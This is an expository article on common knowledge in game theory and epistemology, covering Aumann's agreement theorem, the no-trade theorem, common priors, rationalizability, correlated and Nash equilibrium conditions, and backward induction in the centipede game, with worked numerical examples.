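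The new notion is also further from the ordinary idea of shared awareness. Ann has her part of the common knowledge when the pigeon leaves, hours before Bob knows anything. *Common Knowledge, Regained* accepts an even stranger case from the film *Back to the Future Part II*, in which a man posts a letter in 1885 for delivery in 1955 and dies long before it arrives. Facts that change over time also need care. If Ann writes on Monday, when it is raining, and Bob reads her letter on Tuesday, when it is sunny, it can be common knowledge between them that she is certain it is raining "today" and he is certain it is not.

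Still, the demand for simultaneity came from applying a definition made for a single moment to events that unfold over time, which can reasonably be done in more than one way. The new definition keeps the fixed point and a version of the induction rule, and it yields a version of Aumann's agreement theorem. It seems to capture what people need from common knowledge in trades, contracts and plans with deadlines, but actions that must happen at exactly the same time still require the traditional definition.

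Neither definition helps when messages may get lost, because sending and receiving then no longer co-occur. *Common Knowledge, Regained* does not count this as a defect, because the usual consequences of common knowledge also fail in Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, a version of the generals' problem with probabilities and payoffs. On this view, a notion that held there should not be called common knowledge. Harvey Lederman instead attributes both puzzles to the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. In 2023, Meir Friedenberg and Halpern proposed a related notion that does hold in the e-mail game, based on what each agent believes if and when it acts.

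The new definition of common knowledge could be applied to blockchains, which are shared records kept on many computers. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. People receive its rules at different and unpredictable times, so the rules can never become common knowledge in the traditional sense. Under the new definition, the rules can become common knowledge among the participants as each receives them, but only if the network is certain to deliver them to everyone. *Common Knowledge, Regained* suggests using the definition in economic analyses of such systems but does not include an analysis of this kind.

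## Can people with the same prior agree to disagree?

Aumann defined common knowledge to prove a theorem about opinions. Suppose two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probability distribution over the possible states, and then learn different things. Each person's posterior for an event A is the probability they give it after taking their own information into account. Aumann proved that if these posteriors are common knowledge, they are equal. This holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is. They can therefore disagree only when their posteriors are not common knowledge, which is the sense in which they cannot "agree to disagree".

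In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall that when they came across Aumann's paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. Aumann published the theorem "with some diffidence" because the proof is so short.

### The proof

Let p be the prior, and let M be the cell of the meet that contains the actual state. An event is common knowledge at that state exactly when it contains all of M.

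1. If it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for A is q_1, then agent 1's posterior is q_1 at every state in M.
2. M consists of whole cells of agent 1, which do not overlap. Call them B_1, …, B_k. In each of them p(A ∩ B_j)/p(B_j) = q_1, so p(A ∩ B_j) = q_1 p(B_j).
3. Adding these equations over all the cells gives p(A ∩ M) = q_1 p(M). Therefore q_1 = p(A ∩ M)/p(M), which is the probability of A given M.
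4. M also consists of whole cells of agent 2, so the same steps give q_2 = p(A ∩ M)/p(M). The two posteriors are equal.

The proof averages each agent's posteriors over M, weighting each cell by its probability. This average is always the probability of A given M, however the agent's cells divide M, so it is the same for both agents even when their posteriors differ. Common knowledge adds only that each agent's posterior is constant throughout M. Each posterior therefore equals the average, and the two agents' posteriors are equal.

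### A disagreement that both people know about

Aumann's example shows that two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. There are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Agent 1 has the cells {a,b} and {c,d}, and agent 2 has {a,b,c} and {d}. The event A is {a,d}, and the true state is a.

Agent 1 gives A probability 1/2, and agent 2 gives it 1/3. Agent 2 knows agent 1's posterior, since it is 1/2 in every state. Agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior, since it is 1/3 at both a and b. But agent 2 cannot rule out c. At c, agent 1 could not rule out d, where agent 2 would be certain of A. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior. The meet's only cell contains all four states, and over that cell agent 2's posterior averages (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2, the same as agent 1's.

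Now suppose the two agents take turns stating their posteriors aloud. Each statement works like a public announcement and deletes the states where the speaker would have said something else.

| Statement at state a | Rules out | Agent 1's cells afterwards | Agent 2's cells afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: "1/2" | nothing | {a,b}, {c,d} | {a,b,c}, {d} |
| Agent 2: "1/3" | d | {a,b}, {c} | {a,b,c} |
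| Agent 1: "1/2" | c | {a,b} | {a,b} |
| Agent 2: "1/2" | nothing | {a,b} | {a,b} |

Agent 1's second "1/2" rules out c. With d already ruled out, agent 1 would have known at c that A was false and would have said "0".

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the agents' partitions are finite. Until the posteriors are common knowledge, someone's next statement must rule out a state, and this can happen only finitely many times. However, for any number n, there is an example where both agents repeat their conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at the nth.

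People who agree in this way may still know less than they would if they had shared their evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a 2024 work on how Bayesians exchange information, gives a simple case.

Alice and Bob each see the result of their own fair coin toss and want to estimate the probability that the two results differ. Each says "1/2", so they agree from the start, although together they could work out the answer. If Bob's coin instead lands heads with probability 0.51, Alice's estimate is 0.49 when she has seen heads and 0.51 when she has seen tails, so Bob can infer what she saw once she states it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for almost every prior, people need only a single step to reach the posterior they would have had after pooling their evidence.

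### How many messages does agreement take?

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that honest, rational people can come close to agreement quickly by exchanging estimates. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns stating their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, they need at most 64 messages to be within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4. The bound does not depend on how much Alice and Bob know. Before proving this, Aaronson had conjectured that such people go on disagreeing because the conversation needed to reach agreement, though finite, could take longer than their lifetimes.

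The proof keeps track of the squares of the estimates. Alice states her estimate x, and Bob combines it with his own information to form a new estimate y. Averaged over all the states where she would have said x, his new estimate is also x, because both numbers average the same quantity over the same states. It follows that

mean of y² − mean of x² = mean of (y − x)²,

where the prior supplies the weights. If the two are still more than ε apart with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is more than δε². Each message therefore raises the mean square of the latest estimate by more than δε². This mean can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. In the four-state example, agent 1's first estimate has mean square 1/4, agent 2's reply has mean square 1/3, and the mean squared gap between them is 1/12.

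Alice and Bob need only send two-bit messages rather than exact probabilities, which may take many digits to state. Both calculate what an onlooker with no private information would estimate from the conversation so far. Each then says only whether their own estimate is well above, well below or close to the onlooker's. The number of messages is still at most a constant times 1/(δε²).

The calculations are a bigger obstacle. The running time of Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power doesn't increase with how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which makes the procedure impractical.

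Later work considers people who say only what they would do. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that they reach approximate agreement after a number of rounds proportional to 1/(εδ), even if they have beliefs about many quantities. But *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that if two people take turns naming the action they think best until they agree, they can need arbitrarily many bits, even for some decisions that could be made with little communication.

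### Why refuse a bet that looks good?

If people with the same prior cannot knowingly hold different opinions, they should not be able to bet on those differences either. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a result of this kind for markets in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. Suppose risk-averse traders have traded until no further exchange could benefit one of them without harming another. They then receive private information, and someone proposes a new trade. If it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone finds it acceptable, everyone is indifferent to it. If the traders are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade at all.

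The earlier trading has already met any need for insurance, so the only motive left is the hope of a favourable bet. But the other side's willingness to accept the bet is evidence that it is a bad one. Like Aumann's proof, this one uses a cell of the meet, M. If the trade is commonly acceptable, everyone finds it acceptable at every state in M. The traders could therefore have signed a contract, before anyone had private information, to make this trade whenever the state was in M. If anyone strictly gained from that contract, the earlier trading would have left a beneficial exchange unmade, contrary to the assumption.

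The traders' priors may differ about the facts that determine their payoffs, as long as the traders agree on how likely each piece of information is given those facts.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the role of common knowledge with a bet, which we can imagine is about a harvest. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the harvest is good and pays him a dollar if it is bad. There are five possible signals, and Ann and Bob each learn only part of what the signal is.

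| Signal | Probability with good harvest | Probability with bad harvest | Ann cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4, 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Ann assigns probability 0.20/0.30 = 2/3 to a good harvest, and Bob assigns probability 2/3 to a bad one, so both like the bet. Ann can also work out that Bob would like it at signal 4, where he would assign probability 5/9 to a bad harvest. Neither therefore seems to learn anything from the other's acceptance.

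But Bob would refuse at signal 1, because he would know that the harvest was likely to be good. So if Ann has narrowed the signal down to 1 or 2 and Bob accepts, it must be 2, where a bad harvest is three times as likely as a good one, and she should refuse. Similarly, Ann would refuse at signal 5, so Bob should refuse when he has narrowed it down to 4 or 5. They can now both accept only at signal 3, where the bet is even, so they both refuse if they dislike risk at all.

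Milgrom and Stokey show that there is an equilibrium in which prices change to reflect all the traders' private information, even though nobody trades. Real traders often have other motives, such as a need for cash, but when people trade purely to profit from their information, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false.

### When can people commonly know that they agree?

Aumann's theorem rules out common knowledge of different posteriors. In *Agreeing to agree* (2011), Lehrer and Samet asked when people can have common knowledge that their posteriors are the same.

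- **Both firms have the same result.** Let each of the two matching outcomes have prior probability p, and each of the two mixed outcomes q. Both firms then give this event probability p/(p + q) in every state, so their agreement is common knowledge.
- **Firm 1 makes a loss and firm 2 a profit.** If firm 1 makes a profit, it knows that this event is false. Its posterior is therefore 0 in some states, and the firms cannot have common knowledge that they both give the event some probability strictly between 0 and 1.

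Two firms can commonly agree on a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for an event only if it is common knowledge that neither can tell whether the event holds. With finitely many states, if this condition holds in at least one state, some common prior makes the agreement possible. With infinitely many states, the condition is not enough. Suppose each firm's profit can be any whole number, positive or negative, and the event is that firm 2's profit is higher. It is always common knowledge that neither firm can tell whether the event holds, but no common prior makes such an agreement possible.

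Lehrer and Samet's general condition is that there must be a nonempty finite event F where the firms' ignorance is common knowledge, and remains so after they learn that F holds. No finite F meets this condition for the question of whose profit is higher. If firm 1 is still unsure when its profit is the largest it can be in F, then F must contain a state where firm 2's profit is larger still. In that state, firm 2 would know that its profit was higher. The condition can be met for the event that the profits are equal. If each firm's profit is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely, both firms always give this event probability 1/2.

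### Must rational people start from the same prior?

The theorem fails without a common prior. Suppose Ann's prior probability of rain is 0.3 and Bob's is 0.7, and neither has any private information. If they tell each other their opinions, neither learns anything about the weather, so they still disagree.

Harsanyi argued that such differences have no rational basis. He held that people who have always had the same information should give the same probabilities, so any difference must come from a difference in information. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented.

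Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists readily accept that people have personal tastes but not that they have personal probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both from a person's preferences. He also suggests a simple argument against common priors. Apparently rational people often disagree in public, which they could not do if they had common priors.

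Aaronson supports the other side with an argument from Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their friends or teachers. Before that influence they had the same prior, so their different priors were really posteriors. The causes may go back as far as their genes, but it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion more because of the genes they happen to have. Hanson (2006) formalized this argument, showing that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. These arguments give people a reason to distrust their own priors, but do not determine which prior they should share.

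It is also unclear what a prior is if there was never a time before people had private information. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) responds by describing the assumption in terms of people's present beliefs. Yossi Feinberg proved that, under certain conditions, a group's beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when no outsider could make a sure profit by betting with its members. On this reading, a common prior is a kind of consistency among people's present opinions, and they need never have held the prior itself.

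*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* points out that dropping the common prior assumption doesn't mean that "anything can happen". For example, Ziv Hellman proved that if people's priors are close in a suitable sense, posteriors that are common knowledge must also be close.

### Doubts about how other people reason

Even with a common prior, the proof relies on assumptions that Aumann's statement of the theorem leaves out. Lederman identifies four in his thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*. It must be common knowledge

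- which prior everyone shares,
- that everyone updates it by Bayes's rule, which means ruling out the states their evidence excludes and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1,
- that everyone who knows something knows that they know it, and
- that everyone updates only on truths.

If any one of these fails, people with a common prior can agree to disagree. Lederman gives an example for each.

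In the example about updating, Arnheim and Diotima consider six equally likely states. Arnheim's cells are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and Diotima's are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. The event is {1,6}, and the true state is 1. Arnheim gives the event probability 1/3 in every state. Diotima correctly gives it 1/2 at states 1 and 2, but at the other four states she would mistakenly give it 1/2 too, when Bayes's rule gives 1/4. Their posteriors, 1/3 and 1/2, are therefore common knowledge and yet differ, even though both have updated correctly at the true state. They can disagree because Arnheim cannot rule out state 3, where Diotima would have made the mistake.

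The possibility of error about the facts has the same effect. Suppose there are two states. Ann is certain of the second whichever is true, and Bob considers both possible. If the second is true, neither believes anything false. But it is common belief that Ann gives the first state probability 0 and that Bob gives it more than 0, because he allows that she may be wrong.

In models of this kind, whatever holds at every state is common knowledge. So an economist who assumes that everyone reasons correctly at every state also assumes that nobody doubts anyone else's reasoning. Lederman concludes that the agreement theorem results from these unintended assumptions rather than being a discovery about social life. This conclusion is too strong for people who have good grounds to trust each other's reasoning, but it is a fair warning about applying the theorem to strangers.

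Samet extended the theorem to people who are unaware of their own ignorance, so their information need not form a partition. They must still know only truths and know what they know. The sets of states they consider possible can overlap, so we cannot simply add them up, but these two assumptions let us break them into pieces that do not overlap. For example, the set Watson considers possible when the dog barks is part of the set he considers possible when it is silent. If his posterior is q on both sets, it must also be q on the rest of the larger set. The averaging argument then works as before.

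Samet also showed that the theorem still holds if people sometimes "know" falsehoods, as long as the prior gives probability 0 to the states where this happens. Bob's doubt about Ann violates this condition because he gives positive probability to the state where she is wrong.

### Arguments between real people

When two people go on disagreeing and this is common knowledge, at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false, but the theorem does not show which one. Lederman's examples therefore block Morris's argument, which infers from public disagreement that people have different priors. People who disagree publicly may instead have doubts about each other's reasoning, or their posteriors may not be common knowledge.

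The theorem also doesn't require people to settle on an estimate halfway between their original ones. Suppose Ann and Bob know nothing about a coin's bias and consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each tosses it once in private and sees heads, so each puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If they know that each has tossed it once, they both move to 3/4 when they hear each other's estimates, because they can then tell that both tosses came up heads.

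A conversation can also look unreasonable and still be rational. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that any finite series of opinions could come from two Bayesians with a common prior, as long as the opinion never changes after someone expresses complete certainty. Two people could both say "1/4" several times and then both switch to "3/4". An expert could repeat "3/4" while a student keeps answering "1/4", until the student suddenly agrees. We therefore can't conclude from such a transcript alone that the speakers were irrational or had different priors.

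Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, says 90%. Aaronson points out that if they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she should not be able to predict whether it will be above or below her own. Most people in her position would expect him to move only a little, perhaps to 15%.

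Long disagreements should also be rare. By the argument about squares, before two such people start talking, they should think there is at most a 4% chance that each of the next hundred replies will differ from the statement before it by at least 1/2. They should expect to agree, whereas people on opposite sides of an argument seldom expect to convince each other or to change their own minds.

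## What must players of a game commonly know for theory to predict their play?

Aumann's agreement theorem concerns people's opinions about an event. In a game, the event includes what the other players will do, which depends on their opinions about what everyone else will do. Game theorists usually deal with this regress by assuming that the players' rationality is common knowledge. This assumption is enough to predict the outcome of some games, but leaves many outcomes possible in others.

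A game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player is rational if she chooses an action that maximises her expected payoff, given her beliefs. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player could do better by changing only her own action. This definition does not mention what players know or explain why they would end up in such a combination.

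### Three deletions

Row and Column choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Column gets more from M than from R whatever Row does, so M *strictly dominates* R. A rational Column never chooses R, so we can delete it. In the smaller game, Row gets 1 from U and 0 from D whether Column chooses L or M, so we can delete D. Column then gets 0 from L and 2 from M, so we can delete L. This leaves U and M, which form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

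Each deletion needs one more level of knowledge about rationality:

| Deletion | What it requires | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| R | Column is rational | both are rational |
| D | Row is rational and knows that Column is | everyone knows that both are rational (E) |
| L | Column is rational, knows that Row is, and knows that Row knows that he is | everyone knows that everyone knows it (E^2) |

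The players also need to know each other's payoffs to matching levels.

The prediction can fail if the last level is missing. Row does better with D than with U if she thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that Column will choose R. Column would never choose R, but he may suspect that Row doesn't know this. If he therefore thinks she will probably choose D, his best choice is L instead of M, even though both players are rational and he knows that Row is.

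If a game needs k rounds of deletion, E^(k−1) of rationality is enough. Every round removes at least one action and leaves each player at least one, so a game with m rows and n columns needs at most m + n − 2 rounds. As with the muddy children, some finite level is enough for each finite game, but no single finite level is enough for all of them, whereas common knowledge of rationality is.

Predicting play in a game with infinitely many actions can require every level of knowledge of rationality. Suppose Ann and Bob each pick a number from 0 to 100, and each wants to be as close as possible to half the other's number. A rational player never picks more than 50. A rational player who knows that the other is rational never picks more than 25, and at the next level the limit is 12.5. Every finite level leaves some positive numbers possible, and only common knowledge of rationality rules out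 everything except 0. According to *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (2025), Chen and colleagues proved in 2007 that a suitable deletion procedure leaves, in any game, exactly the outcomes compatible with common knowledge of rationality.

### What common knowledge of rationality leaves open

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently asked what players might do if they had common knowledge only of the game and their rationality. They called the actions that remain possible *rationalizable*. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, explain that an action is justifiable if it is best given some belief about the other player's actions. It is rationalizable if that belief gives positive probability only to actions that are themselves justifiable by a belief of the same kind, and so on without end.

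With two players and finitely many actions, the rationalizable actions are the ones that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions. An action is also dominated if a random mixture of other actions always does better. For example, suppose one action always pays 1, a second pays 3 in one case and 0 in the other, and a third pays 0 in the first case and 3 in the other. The first action is never best, because whatever the player believes, the second or third has an expected payoff of at least 1.5. The philosophical and mathematical literature has many versions of this link between deletion and common belief in rationality. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, extends it to more games with infinitely many strategies, and follows the economist Adam Brandenburger in calling it the "Fundamental Theorem" of the field.

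Sometimes deletion removes no strategies, as in the following game from *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987). The numbers are Row's payoffs, and Column loses whatever Row wins.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, but every action in the game is rationalizable. Row can justify choosing Middle by expecting Centre. Column can justify Centre by expecting Bottom, Row can justify Bottom by expecting Right, and Column can justify Right by expecting Middle, which completes a loop that makes all four actions rationalizable. Row can also justify Top by expecting Left, and Column can justify Left by expecting Top.

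With three or more players, the answer also depends on whether a player may believe that the others' actions are correlated. In an example by Brandenburger and Dekel, Ann chooses U or D, Bob chooses L or R, and Carol chooses one of three bets. She wins 1 from the first bet if Ann chooses U, 1 from the second if Ann chooses D, and 0.7 from the third if Ann and Bob choose either U and L or D and R. If Carol thinks that these two pairs each have probability 1/2, she expects to win 0.7 from the third bet and 0.5 from either of the others.

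If Carol must treat Ann's and Bob's choices as independent, she should never bet on the pairs. The chance that one of the two pairs occurs is then an average of the probabilities of U and D, so it never exceeds the larger of the two, and she would win more by betting on Ann's more likely action. Bernheim and Pearce required independence. Brandenburger and Dekel think that independence suits players in separate laboratory rooms, but that correlated beliefs are more appropriate if players may be responding to signals not included in the game.

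### Adding a common prior

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or dare. In Aumann's version, they get 6 each if both yield and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Daring is best for a driver who thinks the other will yield with probability above 2/3, and yielding is best if that probability is lower. All four outcomes are therefore rationalizable, including the crash.

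Now suppose that a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver privately what to do. Neither driver can gain by disobeying. A driver who hears "yield" thinks that the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare", so yielding is worth 4 and daring 3.5. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so daring is worth 7 and yielding 6.

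This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player who learns only her own part would gain by departing from it. The drivers get 5 each on average. No Nash equilibrium, or lottery over Nash equilibria, gives both of them that much.

Aumann proved that rational players with a common prior behave as if they had such a mediator. In his model, a state describes what each player does and knows. If all the players are rational at every state, the prior probabilities of their actions form a correlated equilibrium. Rationality is then common knowledge, since whatever holds at every state is common knowledge. Conversely, if rationality is common knowledge at the actual state, the players are rational at every state in that state's cell of the meet, and we can discard all the states outside it.

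The proof is short. A rational player's action maximizes her expected payoff within each cell of her information partition, so she cannot gain in any cell by following a rule such as "dare whenever I would have yielded". Averaging over the cells, weighted by the prior, shows that no such rule would benefit her overall, as a correlated equilibrium requires. Aumann also proved the converse, that every correlated equilibrium can arise in this way.

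Without a common prior, the result is much weaker. In the game with Top and Left, suppose that Row only ever chooses Middle or Bottom, and Column only Centre or Right. Row wins 9 from Column if they choose Middle and Centre or Bottom and Right, and loses 9 otherwise. Row thinks her chance of winning is 2/3 whichever she chooses, while Column thinks it is 1/3. Each expects to win 3 from the other and would expect only 2 from switching to Top or Left. With a common prior, the only correlated equilibrium is Top and Left.

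Brandenburger and Dekel showed how correlated equilibrium is related to rationalizability. If priors may differ, and players must choose optimally even on information to which they gave prior probability 0, then the actions they can take are exactly the rationalizable ones, provided correlated beliefs are allowed. The common prior therefore accounts for what correlated equilibrium adds to rationalizability.

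### Nash equilibrium with two players

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) show that players need to know much less for a Nash equilibrium than game theorists long supposed. The usual view was that it required common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality or of their strategies, and the paper quotes several writers who said so, including Aumann and Brandenburger themselves.

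If every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium. Nobody needs to know that anyone else is rational. But this assumes that the players can already predict each other, which is what we wanted to explain.

Aumann and Brandenburger therefore turned to *conjectures*, the probabilities that players give to each other's actions. In the third Nash equilibrium of chicken, each driver yields with probability 2/3. They interpret the 2/3 as the other driver's uncertainty, so neither driver has to choose at random. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know

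- both players' payoffs,
- that both are rational, and
- both players' conjectures.

Suppose Bob's conjecture assigns positive probability to one of Ann's actions. Bob knows that Ann is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, so the action must be best for her given that conjecture. The same holds for Ann's conjecture about Bob. One level of knowledge is therefore enough to ensure that each conjecture assigns positive probability only to best responses to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

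If the two drivers in chicken, Ann and Bob, are each 90% confident that the other will yield, both dare. This is rationalizable but could not happen if Ann knew Bob's conjecture, because she would then know that he was going to dare. If each driver instead thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3, and both know this, their conjectures are in equilibrium. But yielding and daring are then equally good, so the theory doesn't predict what the drivers will do, and they may still crash.

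A person can know another's conjecture, though this may seem unlikely. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. She can then know what he expects of her, even if he doesn't know that she knows.

For two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, drop even the assumption that the players know each other to be rational. They consider a rule that picks out "plausible" actions in a game and in every smaller game made by deleting actions. The rule must ensure that a single belief makes all of a player's plausible actions best, and that plausible actions remain plausible after we delete implausible ones.

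If we delete only Column's implausible actions, Row's plausible actions stay plausible, so they are all best responses to a single belief about Column's plausible actions. Likewise, Column's plausible actions are all best responses to a single belief about Row's plausible actions. These two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium, so only Top and Left can be plausible in the game where every action was rationalizable.

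The players must still share the understanding that plausible actions stay plausible, so this approach replaces one shared assumption with another. It also predicts less in games with several equilibria. In a coordination game, its conditions allow any equilibrium, and Brandl and Brandt leave the choice to convention.

### Three players or more

In a game with three players, two of them may have different conjectures about the third. Even when they agree, mutual knowledge of the conjectures is not enough. Aumann and Brandenburger show this with a game in which Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins 1 if they match, and Colin wins 1 if they differ. Matt, whose choice does not affect them, can take a certain 2 or make a bet that pays 3 if they match and nothing if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails, so the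 bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt takes the 2.

Their common prior divides the states among three boxes. Within each box, the four combinations of heads and tails are equally likely. Rowena and Colin know which box they are in, and Matt sees only a signal:

| Box | Probability of each combination | Matt's signal if they match | Matt's signal if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/52 | b | a |
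| 2 | 3/52 | c | b |
| 3 | 1/52 | d | c |

If Matt sees c, either they match and are in box 2, or they differ and are in box 3. The first is three times as likely, so he assigns probability 3/4 to a match. The bet is then worth 2.25, and he takes it. The same is true if he sees b. With d he is sure to win the bet, and with a he is sure to lose it, so he is rational at every state.

Suppose they are in box 2 and Matt sees c. Rowena and Colin know that he has seen b or c, so they know his conjecture and that he will bet. Matt knows they are in box 2 or 3, and in either box Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails and are certain that Matt will bet. All three therefore know all the conjectures, and they agree about what each person is likely to do. But these conjectures are not a Nash equilibrium, because betting is a mistake if Rowena and Colin are each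 equally likely to show heads or tails and choose independently.

The conjectures are not common knowledge. Rowena cannot rule out that Matt saw b. If he did, he could not rule out box 1, where she would not be certain that he would bet. With more boxes, the conjectures can be mutual knowledge to any finite level and still not form an equilibrium.

For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger require a common prior, mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, and common knowledge of the conjectures. The agreement theorem then implies that any two players have the same conjecture about a third. Rowena's conjecture about the others is also the same at every state in the relevant cell of the meet, whatever she does there, so her action carries no information about theirs. The same is true of every player, so the actions are independent, and Matt could not think a match more likely than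 its usual 1/2.

So the conditions include common knowledge only when there are at least three players, and then only of the players' conjectures. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

### A move that should never happen

When players move in turn, one of them may see another do something that common knowledge of rationality ruled out. The usual example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In a short version, Ann moves first and third and Bob moves second. At each move, the player can stop the game or continue.

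| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

By backward induction, Ann would stop at move 3, because 4 is more than 3. Bob would therefore stop at move 2, where he gets 4, and so Ann stops at once. They end up with 2 and 1, although both would have done better by reaching move 3.

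Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward induction outcome in games where players see every earlier move. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives the proof for finite games without relevant ties. It defines a player as rational if, at every point where she might have to move, including points the game never reaches, she does not know of another strategy that would give her a higher payoff from there on. The proof works backward from the last moves. At each earlier move, the player knows what rational players would do later, so it would be irrational to choose anything other than the backward induction move.

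Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and Cristina Bicchieri objected that the argument undermines itself. Ann stops because of what she expects Bob to do at move 2. But if their rationality is common knowledge, Bob never gets to move. If he did, he would have to give up part of what he thought was common knowledge. Pacuit and Roy discuss a similar game and suggest that Bob might conclude that Ann doubted his rationality, misjudged his view of her, or made a mistake.

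If Ann made a mistake, she might make another, and Bob does better to continue if he thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that she will continue at move 3. A rational player could therefore gain by seeming irrational. If Ann thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that Bob will react this way, she should continue at move 1, planning to stop at move 3 and collect 4.

The objection does not apply if the players know less. It is enough for backward induction that both are rational and know this about each other, and that Ann also knows that Bob knows she is rational. If Ann continues anyway, Bob can suppose that she doubted his rationality, and still expect her to stop at move 3. But if he knew that she knew all this, he could not explain her move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicchieri concluded that backward induction can fail when players have too many levels of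 mutual knowledge as well as too few.

### What would Bob believe?

Binmore later wrote that his claim about what rational players would do after such a deviation was "now generally accepted", but that Aumann had defended the claim that they would never deviate. Experts continued to disagree about Aumann's theorem. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* mentions a two-and-a-half-hour round table on the subject in 1998.

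Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, argues that whether a choice is rational depends on players' current beliefs and on how they would revise them after a surprise. He had also constructed a model in which the players have common knowledge of rationality but do not reach the backward induction outcome. The tutorial reports Halpern's explanation of why this is consistent with Aumann's theorem. Aumann judges Bob's plan for move 2 by what Bob knows at the start of the game, while Stalnaker judges Bob's choice by what he believes in the nearest state where he actually has to move.

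The difference matters in another game with the same order of moves. If Ann stops at move 1, both players get 2. If Bob stops at move 2, both get 1. If Ann stops at move 3, both get nothing, and if nobody stops, both get 3. By backward induction, they should continue to the end.

But suppose Bob is certain that Ann will stop at once. If she surprised him by continuing, he would think her erratic and believe she would stop at move 3 with probability above 2/3. He would then stop and take the certain 1. Ann knows this, so she stops at once and takes the 2. Each choice is best given what the player would believe when making it, and all this can be common knowledge. By Aumann's definition, however, Bob's plan is irrational, because he knows at the start that Ann would continue at move 3.

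Both results are therefore correct, but they assume different definitions of rationality at a move that is never reached. Backward induction is justified if players would keep expecting rational choices from each other whatever had happened so far. This is an assumption about how players revise their beliefs, and it does not follow from common knowledge of rationality at the start of the game.

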